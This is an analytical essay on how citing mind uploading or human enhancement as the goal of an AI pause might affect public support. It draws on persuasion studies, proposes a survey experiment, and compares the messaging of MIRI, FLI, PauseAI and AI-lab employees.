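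None of the messages in these studies mentioned mind uploading or proposed making humans smarter so that they could solve the safety problem. The Engagious scripts came closest. Participants disbelieved promises of longer life and responded strongly to the word "dehumanizing", but both were about AI, and the participants never heard what a pause might be for.

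## What would happen if uploading were given as the purpose

Support for an AI pause would probably fall if campaigners said its purpose was to allow time for uploading. No one appears to have published an experiment that tests uploading, or human enhancement of any kind, as a reason for a pause, so any estimate of the fall has to come from research on other subjects, mainly climate policy, drug advertisements and vaccines.

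Two recent studies come fairly close to testing this. *Human Enhancement Technologies* (Immordino, Macis and colleagues, 2026) is a survey experiment on people's demand for enhancement and how they would want it governed. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how 2,142 Americans responded to positive and negative messages about AI's environmental effects. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. So a short message can change which AI policies people want, but these messages were about the technology's effects, not the purpose of a policy.

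A purpose that people dislike could reduce support for a policy in several ways. They may start to doubt that the problem is real, find the whole argument weaker, or distrust whoever is making it.

### Doubting the danger

Solution aversion is the tendency to doubt that a problem is real because one dislikes the proposed solution. Someone who finds uploading repellent might hear that a pause is meant to make it possible, and decide that AI can't be so dangerous.

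*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) examined this tendency in four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy to address the warming. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), 22 per cent of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, compared with 55 per cent when it relied on the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

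Liberals reacted similarly to a remedy they disliked. People with liberal views on gun control were more likely to play down how often violent break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The climate result is large if taken at face value. The share of Republicans who accepted the warming figure was 33 points, or three-fifths, lower when the proposed solution was regulation than when it was a market solution. But the experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. Even if the climate experiment was the largest and half its participants were Republicans, only about 47 Republicans would have seen each version, and the margin of error on the gap would be about 19 points either way.

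An experiment on COVID-19 in September 2020 partly reproduced the effect. Researchers showed 438 Americans a one-minute video favouring either government regulation or market competition, then asked them to estimate deaths by the end of the year. Conservatives gave higher estimates after the market video, but only for a scenario in which people followed public health guidelines. For a scenario in which people ignored the guidelines, the strength of participants' belief in free markets mattered, rather than whether they called themselves conservative.

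According to FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Voit and colleagues (2026) failed to reproduce a related effect of presenting environmental appeals in terms of conservative values. Their study didn't test solution aversion, but it is a reason to be wary of applying a number from one climate experiment to AI policy.

Solution aversion should also be weaker for a pause than for a carbon tax. In the climate experiment, the disliked remedy was the policy itself, so a Republican who accepted the problem faced a tax he didn't want. A voter who fears AI and dislikes uploading can support a pause and still oppose uploading. That is harder if campaigners insist that only enhanced humans can solve alignment, because the pause and uploading then look like a single package.

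The prospect of uploading might also lower support for a pause by reassuring people who believe it will arrive soon. In one American study, people who read about geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, became less supportive of cutting emissions, though the results of such research are mixed. Most people probably don't expect uploading soon, so this seems a smaller risk than disgust.

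### Weakening the whole argument

Argument dilution happens when people find a strong reason less convincing because they hear a weak one with it. In an example from Scientific American's *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks*, people judging a student called Tom give less weight to his study habits, which are relevant, once they have also heard about his grandparents and his casual games of pool.

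The usual explanation is that people average reasons instead of adding them up. Suppose a listener would give the safety argument 8 points out of 10 and the uploading argument 2. Adding them would raise the case from 8 to 10, but averaging them with equal weight lowers it to 5. A reason can therefore make the case less persuasive even when the listener agrees with it, if it is weaker than the others.

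*The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) tested this in six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In one, 804 people listened to a real 78-second advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full version, and half heard a version three seconds shorter that left out three minor side effects. Those who heard the full version rated the drug's side effects as less severe overall. They also remembered more of the serious ones, so the effect wasn't due to inattention.

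Print advertisements and fact sheets for other drugs gave the same result. Across the experiments, the average difference in perceived severity was 0.285 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 61 per cent of people who saw only the serious side effects would rate the drug as more harmful than the average person who saw the full list did.

The evidence that dilution affects what people want is weaker. In several of the experiments, the longer list had no direct effect on how attractive people found the drug. Sivanathan and Kakkar found only an indirect effect: people who thought the side effects were less severe liked the drug more. A poll on a pause measures what people want, so mentioning uploading could make the case for a pause seem weaker without changing many answers.

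Emphasizing the strongest points can prevent dilution. When Sivanathan and Kakkar printed the serious side effects in large red type and the minor ones in ordinary black, people rated the drug as harmful as they did when only the serious ones were listed. In a separate test, listing the minor side effects last instead of first made no clear difference. A campaigner who wants to mention uploading might therefore limit the damage by making it obvious that safety is the main reason, but saving uploading for the end may not be enough. MIRI's 2024 strategy update mentioned uploading only in its footnotes, but an opponent would presumably emphasize it.

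### Suspecting a hidden aim

People can also accept an argument and still distrust the person making it. The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists challenging the source as one way people resist a message. A listener who decides that campaigners talk about extinction only because they want to be uploaded can dismiss the warning without thinking about AI.

*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) examines how a proposal affects trust in the person who makes it. In the study, 2,453 Americans read part of a newspaper article by a scientist about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version described only the risks, another added a mild proposal, and a third added a controversial one. Participants then rated the scientist's credibility and motives.

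Calling for compulsory flu shots lowered the scientist's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. Calling for limits on coastal development raised it by 0.26 points, and the controversial proposals on marijuana and climate change made no clear difference. The mild proposals never significantly hurt his credibility, and they improved it on two topics. So admitting to a controversial aim doesn't always damage a person's credibility.

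The flu result still shows how citing uploading might do harm. Readers of the compulsory version were less likely to think the scientist wanted to inform or serve the public, and more likely to attribute his proposal to his political views. Beall and colleagues suggest that the flu shots did worse than the coastal limits because the shots would apply to everyone. Uploading intrudes on the body, as a flu shot does, but like the coastal limits it would directly affect few people, at least at first.

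On every topic, participants who thought the scientist wanted personal promotion found him less credible. Suspecting a political motive made no separate difference. If the same is true of AI campaigners, being suspected of wanting uploading for themselves, to avoid death, would hurt them more than being suspected of holding transhumanist views. However, Beall and colleagues could not randomly assign what participants suspected, so people who already distrusted the scientist may have assumed he had bad motives.

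The scientist stated his proposal openly, so this experiment doesn't test how people respond to a hidden aim. Beall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, that comes closer to testing this. When the researchers led people to believe that climate scientists were trying to persuade them, those people trusted a purely informative message about climate change less and a persuasive message more. Audiences apparently object when the way a speaker presents a message doesn't match what they think the speaker wants.

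A campaigner who mentions only safety avoids losing support over uploading at first, but may lose more later if the audience hears about it from someone else. Support may also be easier to reduce than to build. A review of experiments on climate change found that messages designed to create scepticism changed attitudes more than messages designed to promote belief.

### Why support might hold up

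An indefinite pause can look like giving up on technology, and uploading would at least give it a goal. This fits Beall and colleagues' study, in which people sometimes trusted the scientist more when he made a mild proposal for dealing with the risk as well as describing it. Some people who like technology might accept a delay to AI if they thought it led to something better.

Stating an end point probably raises support for a pause only if people think they will live to see it. Verasight asked about a pause lasting until there were stronger regulations, which Congress could pass within a year. Respondents might reasonably take "until uploading works" to mean "for the rest of my life", and a pause that long could easily be less popular than one with no stated end.

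Supporters might also ignore the purpose because the danger matters more to them. Someone who thinks AI could kill her children has a good reason to want it stopped, whatever researchers do with the time. She may regard her allies' interest in uploading as odd but unimportant.

But that applies best to people who think the danger is grave, and many supporters worry more about jobs or children than extinction. Uploading could even look like the same threat to them, because an uploaded worker who ran at a thousand times human speed, and whom an employer could copy at will, would be at least as hard to compete with as a chatbot.

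### How many supporters would have to leave

The Data for Progress poll found 68 per cent support for the Sanders–Casar proposal to pause AI, so support would have to drop by just over 18 points to fall below half. How much support would be lost if uploading were given as the purpose depends on how many of the supporters oppose uploading.

Suppose 59 per cent of the pause's supporters oppose uploading, the same share as among Americans in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. They would make up about 40 per cent of all voters. If only they changed their minds, about 45 per cent of them would have to drop their support to produce the 18-point fall. The table shows the same calculation for the lowest and highest shares consistent with the 2023 survey. It also shows results for a pause that starts with 63 per cent support, the level among Republicans in the Data for Progress poll and for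 the ban in the 2023 survey.

| Share of pause supporters who oppose uploading | Share of them who would have to leave, from 68% support | Share of them who would have to leave, from 63% support |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 76% | 59% |
| 59% | 45% | 35% |
| 94% | 28% | 22% |

These figures combine a 2023 survey of adults with a 2026 poll of likely voters, and the two groups may think differently about uploading. The highest and lowest shares come from people who wanted a ban on AI smarter than humans, not from supporters of the Sanders–Casar proposal. If exactly 59 per cent of the 2026 voters opposed uploading, between 40 and 87 per cent of the proposal's supporters would oppose it. The proposal would then lose its majority if between 31 and 67 per cent of the supporters who oppose uploading withdrew their support.

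The calculation assumes that nobody would start supporting the pause because of uploading. If views on uploading and the pause are unrelated, about 13 per cent of voters neither support the pause nor oppose uploading. Winning over a tenth of them would add 1.3 points to support, and the share of uploading's opponents who would have to leave would rise from 45 to 48 per cent.

It also assumes that only people who oppose uploading would leave. People with no moral objection could also leave because uploading sounds silly to them (argument dilution), and people who like the idea could leave because they don't trust the campaigners (suspicion). If some of them did, the majority could disappear even if fewer opponents of uploading left.

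These experiments on other subjects don't settle whether the pause would lose its majority. If three in five opponents of uploading stopped supporting the pause, a reaction as strong as the Republicans' in the climate experiment, support would fall from 68 to about 44 per cent. If uploading instead lowered everyone's enthusiasm by as much as the minor side effects lowered perceived severity, support would fall to about 57 per cent. The first estimate relies on a small study of a different kind of remedy. The second assumes that an effect on perceived severity applies equally to what people want, but Sivanathan and Kakkar found little effect on what people want. Both estimates could overstate the loss of support.

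The proposal could also fall below 50 per cent support and still have more supporters than opponents. In the Data for Progress poll, only 25 per cent opposed it. If 59 per cent of its supporters dislike uploading and all of them became undecided, supporters would still outnumber opponents by 28 per cent to 25. Opponents would take the lead if 54 per cent of those supporters switched sides instead.

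### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test this by randomly dividing a representative sample into five groups. Everyone would read the same description of a pause and then be asked the same question about supporting it, and the groups would differ only in what they read in between.

| Group | What people read before the question |
|---|---|
| No reason | Nothing more |
| Safety only | Building advanced AI now risks serious harm or human extinction |
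| Uploading only | A pause would give people time to upload human minds and make them smarter |
| Both | The safety argument, and that uploaded humans could use the time to make AI safe |
| Disclosure | The safety argument, followed by an opponent who says that campaigners want the pause to allow time for uploading |

The most important comparison is between the safety-only group and the group that reads both arguments. Including a no-reason group would show how much the safety argument adds, and including an uploading-only group would show whether uploading attracts anyone by itself. If people average the reasons they read, support in the group that reads both should fall between the levels in the two groups that read only one.

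The disclosure group needs its own control group, which would read the safety argument followed by an attack on other grounds, such as cost. Any attack by an opponent could lower support, so without this control researchers couldn't tell whether people were reacting to uploading or just to reading an attack.

The wording of the end point could also confound the result. If one group reads about a pause "until AI is proven safe" and another about a pause "until uploaded humans have made AI safe", the second pause differs in length as well as purpose. The simplest solution is to give every group the same end point and mention uploading only as what people would do during the pause. A later experiment could vary the end point separately.

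To find out why support fell, researchers would also ask participants how dangerous they think AI is, how convincing they found the argument, and what they think the campaigners want. A drop in perceived danger would suggest solution aversion. If people thought AI just as dangerous but the argument weaker, dilution would be more likely. If they mainly thought worse of the campaigners, the problem would be suspicion about motives. Asking about uploading a week or two before the test would show whether the people who withdrew their support were the ones who disliked uploading, without having the subject fresh in their minds during the test.

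Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes, which could inflate support for a pause if it is measured with a single question. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a better measure, averaging three items on slowing AI down and reversing the score on one that opposes regulation. Its measure of support for bans would be less suitable because it includes a ban on AI sentience, which could cover uploads.

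The groups would have to be large. Suppose support is 65 per cent among people who read only the safety argument and 60 per cent among those who read both. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of people needed in each group is then:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ (0.65 − 0.60)² ≈ 1,470

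The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference researchers want to detect. Five groups would need about 7,350 people, more than three times as many as Brodeur and colleagues surveyed. Adding a control group for the disclosure group would bring the total to about 8,800. Detecting a fall from 65 to 55 per cent would need only about 370 people per group.

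## How pause campaigners present their case, and why

Nearly all campaigners for an AI pause base their case on the dangers of AI. Among the main campaigns, only MIRI also proposes making humans smarter, and it gives that proposal much less emphasis than its warning. One of the others, the Future of Life Institute, has criticised people who want to alter humanity.

### What each campaign asks for

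The demand for a pause first reached a wide public through the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which prompted the first polls. By 5 May that year, the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Nate Soares. PauseAI, a volunteer movement, began that month and set out its demands in a proposal the next year (PauseAI, 2024). MIRI published two strategy documents in 2024, one on its mission and one on communications.

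The Future of Life Institute followed its letter with the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025. Hardin (2026) gives the statement's text and the reasons for it in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

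| Text | Demand | When the halt would end | What people would do meanwhile | Enhancement or uploading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, open letter, 2023 | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | Write safety rules and set up regulators | Not proposed |
| MIRI, mission update, January 2024 | International agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI | When humanity understands AI far better and can keep it out of dangerous hands | Some research, or, in a footnote, enhancing humans | Both, in footnotes |
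| MIRI, communications strategy, May 2024 | Worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development | When people know how to build it safely | No plan | Neither |
| PauseAI, proposal, October 2024 | Treaty against training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | When people can build them safely and control them democratically | Review safety research and approve safe training runs | Neither |
| Hardin, Superintelligence Statement, 2025 | Ban on developing superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | No plan | Neither |
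| thezvi, "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | US support for international tools to control the pace of AI | No halt requested | Address risks, improve security and strengthen oversight | Neither |

"Pacing the Frontier" asks for governments to be able to slow AI down if they later decide to. It does not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but it matters to the pause campaign because the request came from inside the industry. By one count based on LinkedIn figures, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

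The campaigns also describe the danger differently. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked whether humans should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate all their jobs, or replace them. Its 2025 announcement lists economic displacement, lost freedoms, lost dignity and threats to national security before extinction. MIRI argues almost entirely from the risk of extinction. A voter who fears for her job could more easily find her reason for supporting a pause in the Institute's texts than in MIRI's.

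#### What the time would be for

The 2023 letter has the most detailed plan, which present-day people would carry out. AI companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Developers would also work with governments on new regulators, tracking of large computing systems, watermarks for AI output, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

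In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute wrote that all this would undoubtedly take longer than six months, and that its central hope was for the companies racing each other to stop and coordinate. It compared the pause to one in the 1970s, when scientists stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). At a 1975 conference at Asilomar, experts banned certain experiments and designed rules for doing others safely, and biotechnology then advanced quickly.

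The comparison works only if people can write adequate rules for AI with the abilities they already have, as the scientists at Asilomar could for recombinant DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that those abilities are enough for superintelligence, so they look for smarter people to write the rules.

PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, and says that if so, nobody should ever train such systems. In the meantime, it proposes that an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency approve large training runs and hold regular meetings on progress in safety research. The restrictions would cover models with more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and any others likely to be more capable than GPT-4. Narrow systems, such as those that diagnose cancer from images, would be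 exempt.

If ordinary researchers fail to solve alignment, PauseAI would extend the pause forever, while supporters of the upload rationale would have uploaded minds try instead. Both positions start from the fear that ordinary researchers will fail, so a campaigner can be very pessimistic about alignment without wanting uploads.

### Who would decide that AI is safe

Most of these groups want AI halted until it is safe, but they disagree about who could judge when that is. The Superintelligence Statement would keep the ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable. Yudkowsky would have little faith in such a consensus. In a post that a commenter quoted under MIRI's mission update, he wrote that he no longer believed civilisation as it stands would solve alignment in 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thought civilisation couldn't tell real alignment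 work from bogus work, so "You'd need intelligence augmentation first."

If Yudkowsky is right, scientists could wrongly agree that superintelligence was safe, governments could lift the ban, and everyone could die. He wants enhancement partly so that the people judging safety would notice the mistake. People who trust a scientific consensus have much less reason to want enhancement.

Another commenter on the MIRI update thought that unenhanced humans might solve alignment within ten years. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, the supposed carrier of light, because they were committed to the wrong concepts. Einstein then made rapid progress without it. So a field can look stuck shortly before a breakthrough,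 but physicists could test Einstein's theory and survive if it was wrong.

The Superintelligence Statement also requires "strong public buy-in" before its ban is lifted, so voters could keep the ban even if uploaded researchers solved alignment and convinced every scientist. PauseAI's demand for democratic control has a similar effect. MIRI's stated objective doesn't require public approval, but it does require that people can keep malicious or incautious actors from getting the systems.

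In September 2025, PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from its public statement because some people thought the word implied that researchers would soon know how to build AI safely. The organisation said its position had not changed. Its founder had already told the Clearer Thinking podcast that the pause should last as long as it takes to make AI provably safe.

That was more candid, but it may have lost some support. When Verasight asked about "a temporary pause", 67 per cent were in favour. A campaign that drops the word "temporary" can't assume that the same share of people would support what it now asks for.

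### How MIRI presents its case

Of these groups, MIRI explains most explicitly why it presents its case as it does, in a communications strategy its communications manager wrote in May 2024. MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their staff, followed by their advisers, especially those with experience in national security. MIRI also wants to reach the public, because elected politicians want to please their constituents.

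The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tells all its audiences that building misaligned smarter-than-human AI "will kill everyone, including their children". MIRI thinks politicians normally compromise, and that a compromise on AI would be too weak to keep anyone alive. It believes politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that their own families would otherwise die.

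Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. They recommended keeping within the Overton window, the range of ideas that count as respectable in politics, and not wasting credibility on "being weird". MIRI rejected the advice for three reasons:

- Other organisations already take the diplomatic approach. Many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but give the public a "watered-down version", so a candid group can fill a gap.
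- Audiences are tired of ordinary politics and know when somebody is manipulating them.
- The measures MIRI wants are so drastic that only the full message could persuade anyone to take them.

The claim about private agreement is hard to check, because MIRI doesn't name the people or organisations. The third reason has some experimental support. In Johanna's study, the frightening article raised support for a pause the most. But that article was about catastrophic risk, not the claim that everyone will die, and she asked about a six-month pause, far less than MIRI wants.

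MIRI expects its bluntness to lead some people to dismiss it or stop inviting it in the short term, but hopes to gain a reputation as "straight shooters with a clear and uncomplicated agenda".

#### Where enhancement comes in

A listener could reasonably question whether the agenda is that uncomplicated. MIRI had reported that Soares and Yudkowsky wanted humanity to pursue uploading and other forms of enhancement, but four months later its strategy mentioned neither. It did explain in general terms why some material would come later. MIRI planned a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the "nuance and complexity" it would need to keep out of the book.

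MIRI also expected people to find its material in stages. Somebody might hear about the danger on a talk show, look up its website or book, and then follow it on social media. The quick, topical material would bring people in, and the lasting material would inform them.

MIRI largely followed this plan. In August 2025, it warned on the front page of its website that the default result of superintelligence is human extinction, and that survival depends on delaying it "for as long as necessary". Enhancement is less prominent. Yudkowsky and Soares mention it in chapter 13 of their book and argue for it at length on the book's website.

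Pause campaigners haven't hidden the second reason. Anyone who reads the book to the end will find it, and the website has a form for biotechnology researchers, investors and policymakers who want to help. But people who only see a television interview or sign a petition may never hear of it, and they could be most of the campaign's supporters.

MIRI's promise to tell "the truth as we know it" could mean answering honestly when asked, or volunteering every belief that could affect somebody's support. Advocates seldom do the latter. A doctor who campaigns against smoking, for example, needn't explain how she thinks hospitals should spend the money saved. But a plan for the time gained by a pause is harder to treat as a side issue if it would change many people's minds about the pause.

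### From uploading to biology

The enhancement that MIRI's leaders now describe is mostly genetic. The reading list on the website for If Anyone Builds It puts seven of its ten works under germline engineering, which means changing or selecting the genes a future child will inherit. Two others concern adults, one on editing genes in the brain and one on brain-computer interfaces, and the last is an overview of methods.

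Three pages of the If Anyone Builds It site deal with human enhancement, but none discusses uploading a mind. The closest is *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, where "Uploading" means loading skills and knowledge into a living brain. Yudkowsky and Soares think even this is a long way off, because scientists don't know how the brain stores beliefs and experience.

They haven't explained why they used uploading as their example in 2024 but don't mention it on these pages. They may not have changed their minds, since it was only an example. There are several possible reasons for concentrating on biology.

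**Feasibility.** Yudkowsky and Soares say they have spoken to biotechnology researchers who see promising ways to begin soon. They mention no similar conversations about emulation, which still lacks the necessary scanning and neuroscience.

On the page about keeping pace with AI, Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a partial understanding of how the brain stores thoughts might give AI researchers ideas before biologists could finish the work. Emulation carries the same risk, but genetic selection largely avoids it because a parent can select an embryo without anyone knowing how its brain will think.

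The *If Anyone Builds It* site's argument that enhanced humans would be trustworthy also fits genetic enhancement better than uploading. Its conditions are that the enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. An exact upload might think and feel like the original person at first. But the advantages Salamon described come from running uploads much faster, copying them and altering them, which are all large, rapid changes.

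Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably worry about enhanced humans seizing power. That worry would be greater with uploads, since one ambitious person could make a thousand copies of themselves.

Nothing Yudkowsky and Soares have published supports the possibility that campaigners also prefer genetics because uploading sounds stranger. They write of a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" who would guide the planet through the transition to superintelligence, a phrase they would probably have avoided if they were trying not to alarm the public.

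Embryo selection wouldn't make the pause short either. The children would need perhaps 25 years to grow up and train as researchers, and more time to solve the problem. If the first were born in 2030, they would start work around 2055, less than a decade before Sandberg's median estimate of 2064 for brain emulation. Changing the genes of living adults could be much quicker if it worked.

#### What smarter people would do

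The website also lists more ways enhanced humans could help than the 2024 footnote did. If they couldn't solve alignment, they might still design better treaties, laws and professional rules. They could also speed up ordinary science and medicine, which would weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI, because people could get many of the same benefits without it.

This argument appeals to voters who worry that a pause would deprive them of new medicines. Its weakness is that faster science would include faster computer science, which would make AI development easier for anyone who violated the pause. The argument therefore assumes that governments can enforce the pause for decades.

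Yudkowsky and Soares insist that human enhancement can't replace the halt. They compare enhanced humans competing with superintelligence to cyborg horses competing with the Model T. Someone might eventually build a mechanical horse as fast as a racing car, but not with 1908 technology, and not before ordinary cars had taken over the roads.

### Why campaigners lead with danger

Yudkowsky and Soares have published their reasons for putting the danger before enhancement, and observers have suggested others. The published reasons are better evidence of their motives, although people don't always know or admit why they choose a message.

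#### The reasons they give

Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032". Without a halt, they expect superintelligence to arrive before enhanced researchers could finish their work. This fits the forecasts of MIRI's researchers. MIRI polled most of them in late 2023, and their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, or about 2032. Someone who believes this has good reason to talk about stopping AI first, whatever they hope to do afterwards.

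**People can agree on a halt without agreeing on what should come after it.** Yudkowsky and Soares offer to work with anyone who wants to shut down frontier AI, and to argue later about whether enhancement should be "illegal or subsidized". This approach suits a treaty, because governments can ban large training runs without deciding anything about embryos or brain scans.

Supporters of a halt may disagree about how it should end. Suppose a religious conservative wants both a halt and a ban on human enhancement. If Yudkowsky is right that 30 to 50 years of work by unenhanced people wouldn't be enough to make superintelligence safe, the halt would have to last far longer than that. She and MIRI could cooperate for decades, but she might be content with a permanent ban on superintelligence, while MIRI wants humanity to build it eventually.

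Yudkowsky and Soares aren't sure that enhancement would work, and they recommend exploring several paths that don't involve AI. They are far more confident about the danger from AI, so it would be odd to base a worldwide campaign on enhancement, the part of the argument they trust least.

These reasons explain why enhancement comes second, but Yudkowsky and Soares didn't say these were why they left out uploading. The reasons appear on a page that openly argues for enhancement, so they are also poor evidence that the two were trying to hide their support for it.

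**MIRI believes AI is dangerous.** In the comments on the update, Wei asked why MIRI relied so heavily on the difficulty of alignment. Wei argued that if civilisation can't tell good alignment work from bad, policymakers can't tell whether MIRI is right about the difficulty either. Wei suggested that MIRI could instead give some of the many other reasons for slowing AI down.

MIRI's side replied that it does use other arguments, but wants to include this one because it is true and MIRI's own support for a halt depends on it. This fits the communications strategy, and the same reasoning applies to enhancement. If a central part of MIRI's case is that alignment is hard for ordinary humans, listeners will want to know who is supposed to solve it.

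#### The reasons observers infer

Campaigners might stay silent on uploading because mentioning it would drive allies away. The Future of Life Institute values a broad coalition. Hardin's announcement of the Superintelligence Statement opens by listing initial signatories from Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope also signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the 50,000 or more signatories are the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

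The statement's signatories disagree about superintelligence itself. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio talks about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating it immoral and completely unnecessary. Both men could sign because the statement sets conditions for lifting the ban but leaves open whether anyone should want to meet them. A sentence recommending uploading would have given some signatories a reason to refuse, but that doesn't show that anyone wanted to include one or took one out.

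"Pacing the Frontier" is the best evidence that campaigners choose words to attract signatures. Thezvi argues that its drafters got so many names by asking only for preparation, by writing about "pacing" rather than pausing, and by leaving the full extent of the danger vague. Thezvi approves of all three. People with different views signed as a result, including two from OpenAI. Leo Gao wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down to survive. Another signatory, who posts as viemccoy, is "not in favor of stopping" and looks forward to many artificial superintelligences living alongside humans.

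Soares called the letter "softpedaling". He objected to its reference to realising AI's potential because that potential includes wiping people out. He also thought "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. Here the wish for a broad coalition made the warning milder, so the desire for more signatures can't generally explain why campaigners emphasise extinction.

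Another possible reason for the letter's caution is regulation. Fortune (2026) describes the wording as careful and slightly vague, and suggests that the drafters may have had this in mind. Anthropic had recently suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its own after government officials raised concerns. Employees might have wanted to avoid prompting tighter controls, or to keep their employers' support.

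Campaigners might avoid mentioning uploading because it would make them look like cranks. People did give MIRI this kind of advice, and such advice may be common in other groups. But MIRI publicly rejected it, and its demand for a worldwide shutdown was already strange enough in 2024 to damage its credibility.

That doesn't fully rule out fear of seeming strange as the explanation, because an organisation can be bold about one unusual idea and cautious about another. Campaigners might think the public can accept an argument about extinction or one about uploading, but not both at once. However, no campaigner appears to have said this publicly, and MIRI's leaders have used their site to propose creating genetically engineered geniuses, so the explanation remains a guess.

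PauseAI and the lab employees don't mention uploading because it isn't part of what they are asking for.

### Whether transhumanist aims lie behind the message

The claim that campaigners warn about AI in order to get uploading has some support in the case of MIRI's leaders. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of MIRI's update quoted a "leading answer" in which humanity would prevent powerful AGI "for long enough to develop human intelligence augmentation, uploading, or some other pathway" out of its present fragility. This comes close to the upload rationale, because the halt is meant to gain time for enhancement. But a line in a forum comment isn't a campaign demand, and this one lists uploading as only one of several options.

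People can want enhanced humans and still sincerely fear extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares say they want smarter humans because they are afraid of AI, and the order of events supports them. MIRI originally aimed to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, and its leaders gave up that aim because they concluded that it was dangerous. If they had only wanted to transcend human limits, they could have kept to it, since it was a faster route to a radically different future.

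#### Campaigners who reject altering humans

The Future of Life Institute has come out against at least some transhumanist aims. Its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) complains in the preamble that "An influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself," and contrasts this with a future in which AI tools help people and strengthen families. The document links to *The Merge*, a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about humans and machines combining. The Institute may therefore have been thinking more of people in the AI industry than of MIRI, but the wording would cover anyone who wants to upload or genetically redesign humans.

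The signatories endorsed only the spirit of the declaration's principles, and not necessarily the preamble, which appears in the Institute's name alone. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes the groups behind the declaration as faith organisations, conservative media voices, trade unions and progressive campaigners.

Some of the principles would be a problem for uploads if the law treated them as AI systems. Under the principles, AI systems must not have legal personhood, and nobody should design one that deserves it. An upload that really was the original person would deserve it by definition. The principles also forbid AI systems that can replicate themselves, but the ability to make copies is part of what would make uploaded researchers so productive. The drafters were presumably thinking of chatbots and their successors, but anyone planning to upload people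 would need an exemption.

The Institute's 2023 letter also supports this. In a footnote, it lists human cloning, germline modification and eugenics among the technologies that society has paused because of their possible catastrophic effects. Soares signed the letter, even though germline modification is close to the main subject of the book website's reading list. He may not have agreed with the footnote, since most signatories didn't help draft the letter and the Institute accepted that not all of them agreed with every part of it.

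#### Campaigners with other aims

PauseAI's *FAQ* describes most of the organisation's members as "techno-optimists", many of whom like gadgets or work in AI development. According to PauseAI, many had been excited about what AI could do for humanity and were sad to conclude that it might be an existential risk. Some may well find uploading appealing, but people can like technology without wanting to live in a computer, and PauseAI is describing its members' attitudes, not the purpose of the pause.

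One of PauseAI's policies would even hinder uploading. The group fears that people will eventually be able to train a superintelligence on home computers, so it suggests that governments consider limiting advances in computer hardware, including new photonic chips, which compute with light. Whole brain emulation may need more computing power than exists today. A group that secretly wanted a pause to allow time for uploading would have little reason to limit the hardware that uploads would run on.

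"Pacing the Frontier" is even further from the upload rationale. The letter, signed by employees who build AI, opens with the claim that AI could help to create a dramatically better future. Viemccoy, who wants to eliminate death and disease, expects to do so with artificial superintelligence and promises to make sure that any pause ends. Eliminating death and disease is a transhumanist aim in the broad sense, but expecting superintelligence to achieve it gives Viemccoy a reason to keep the pause short.

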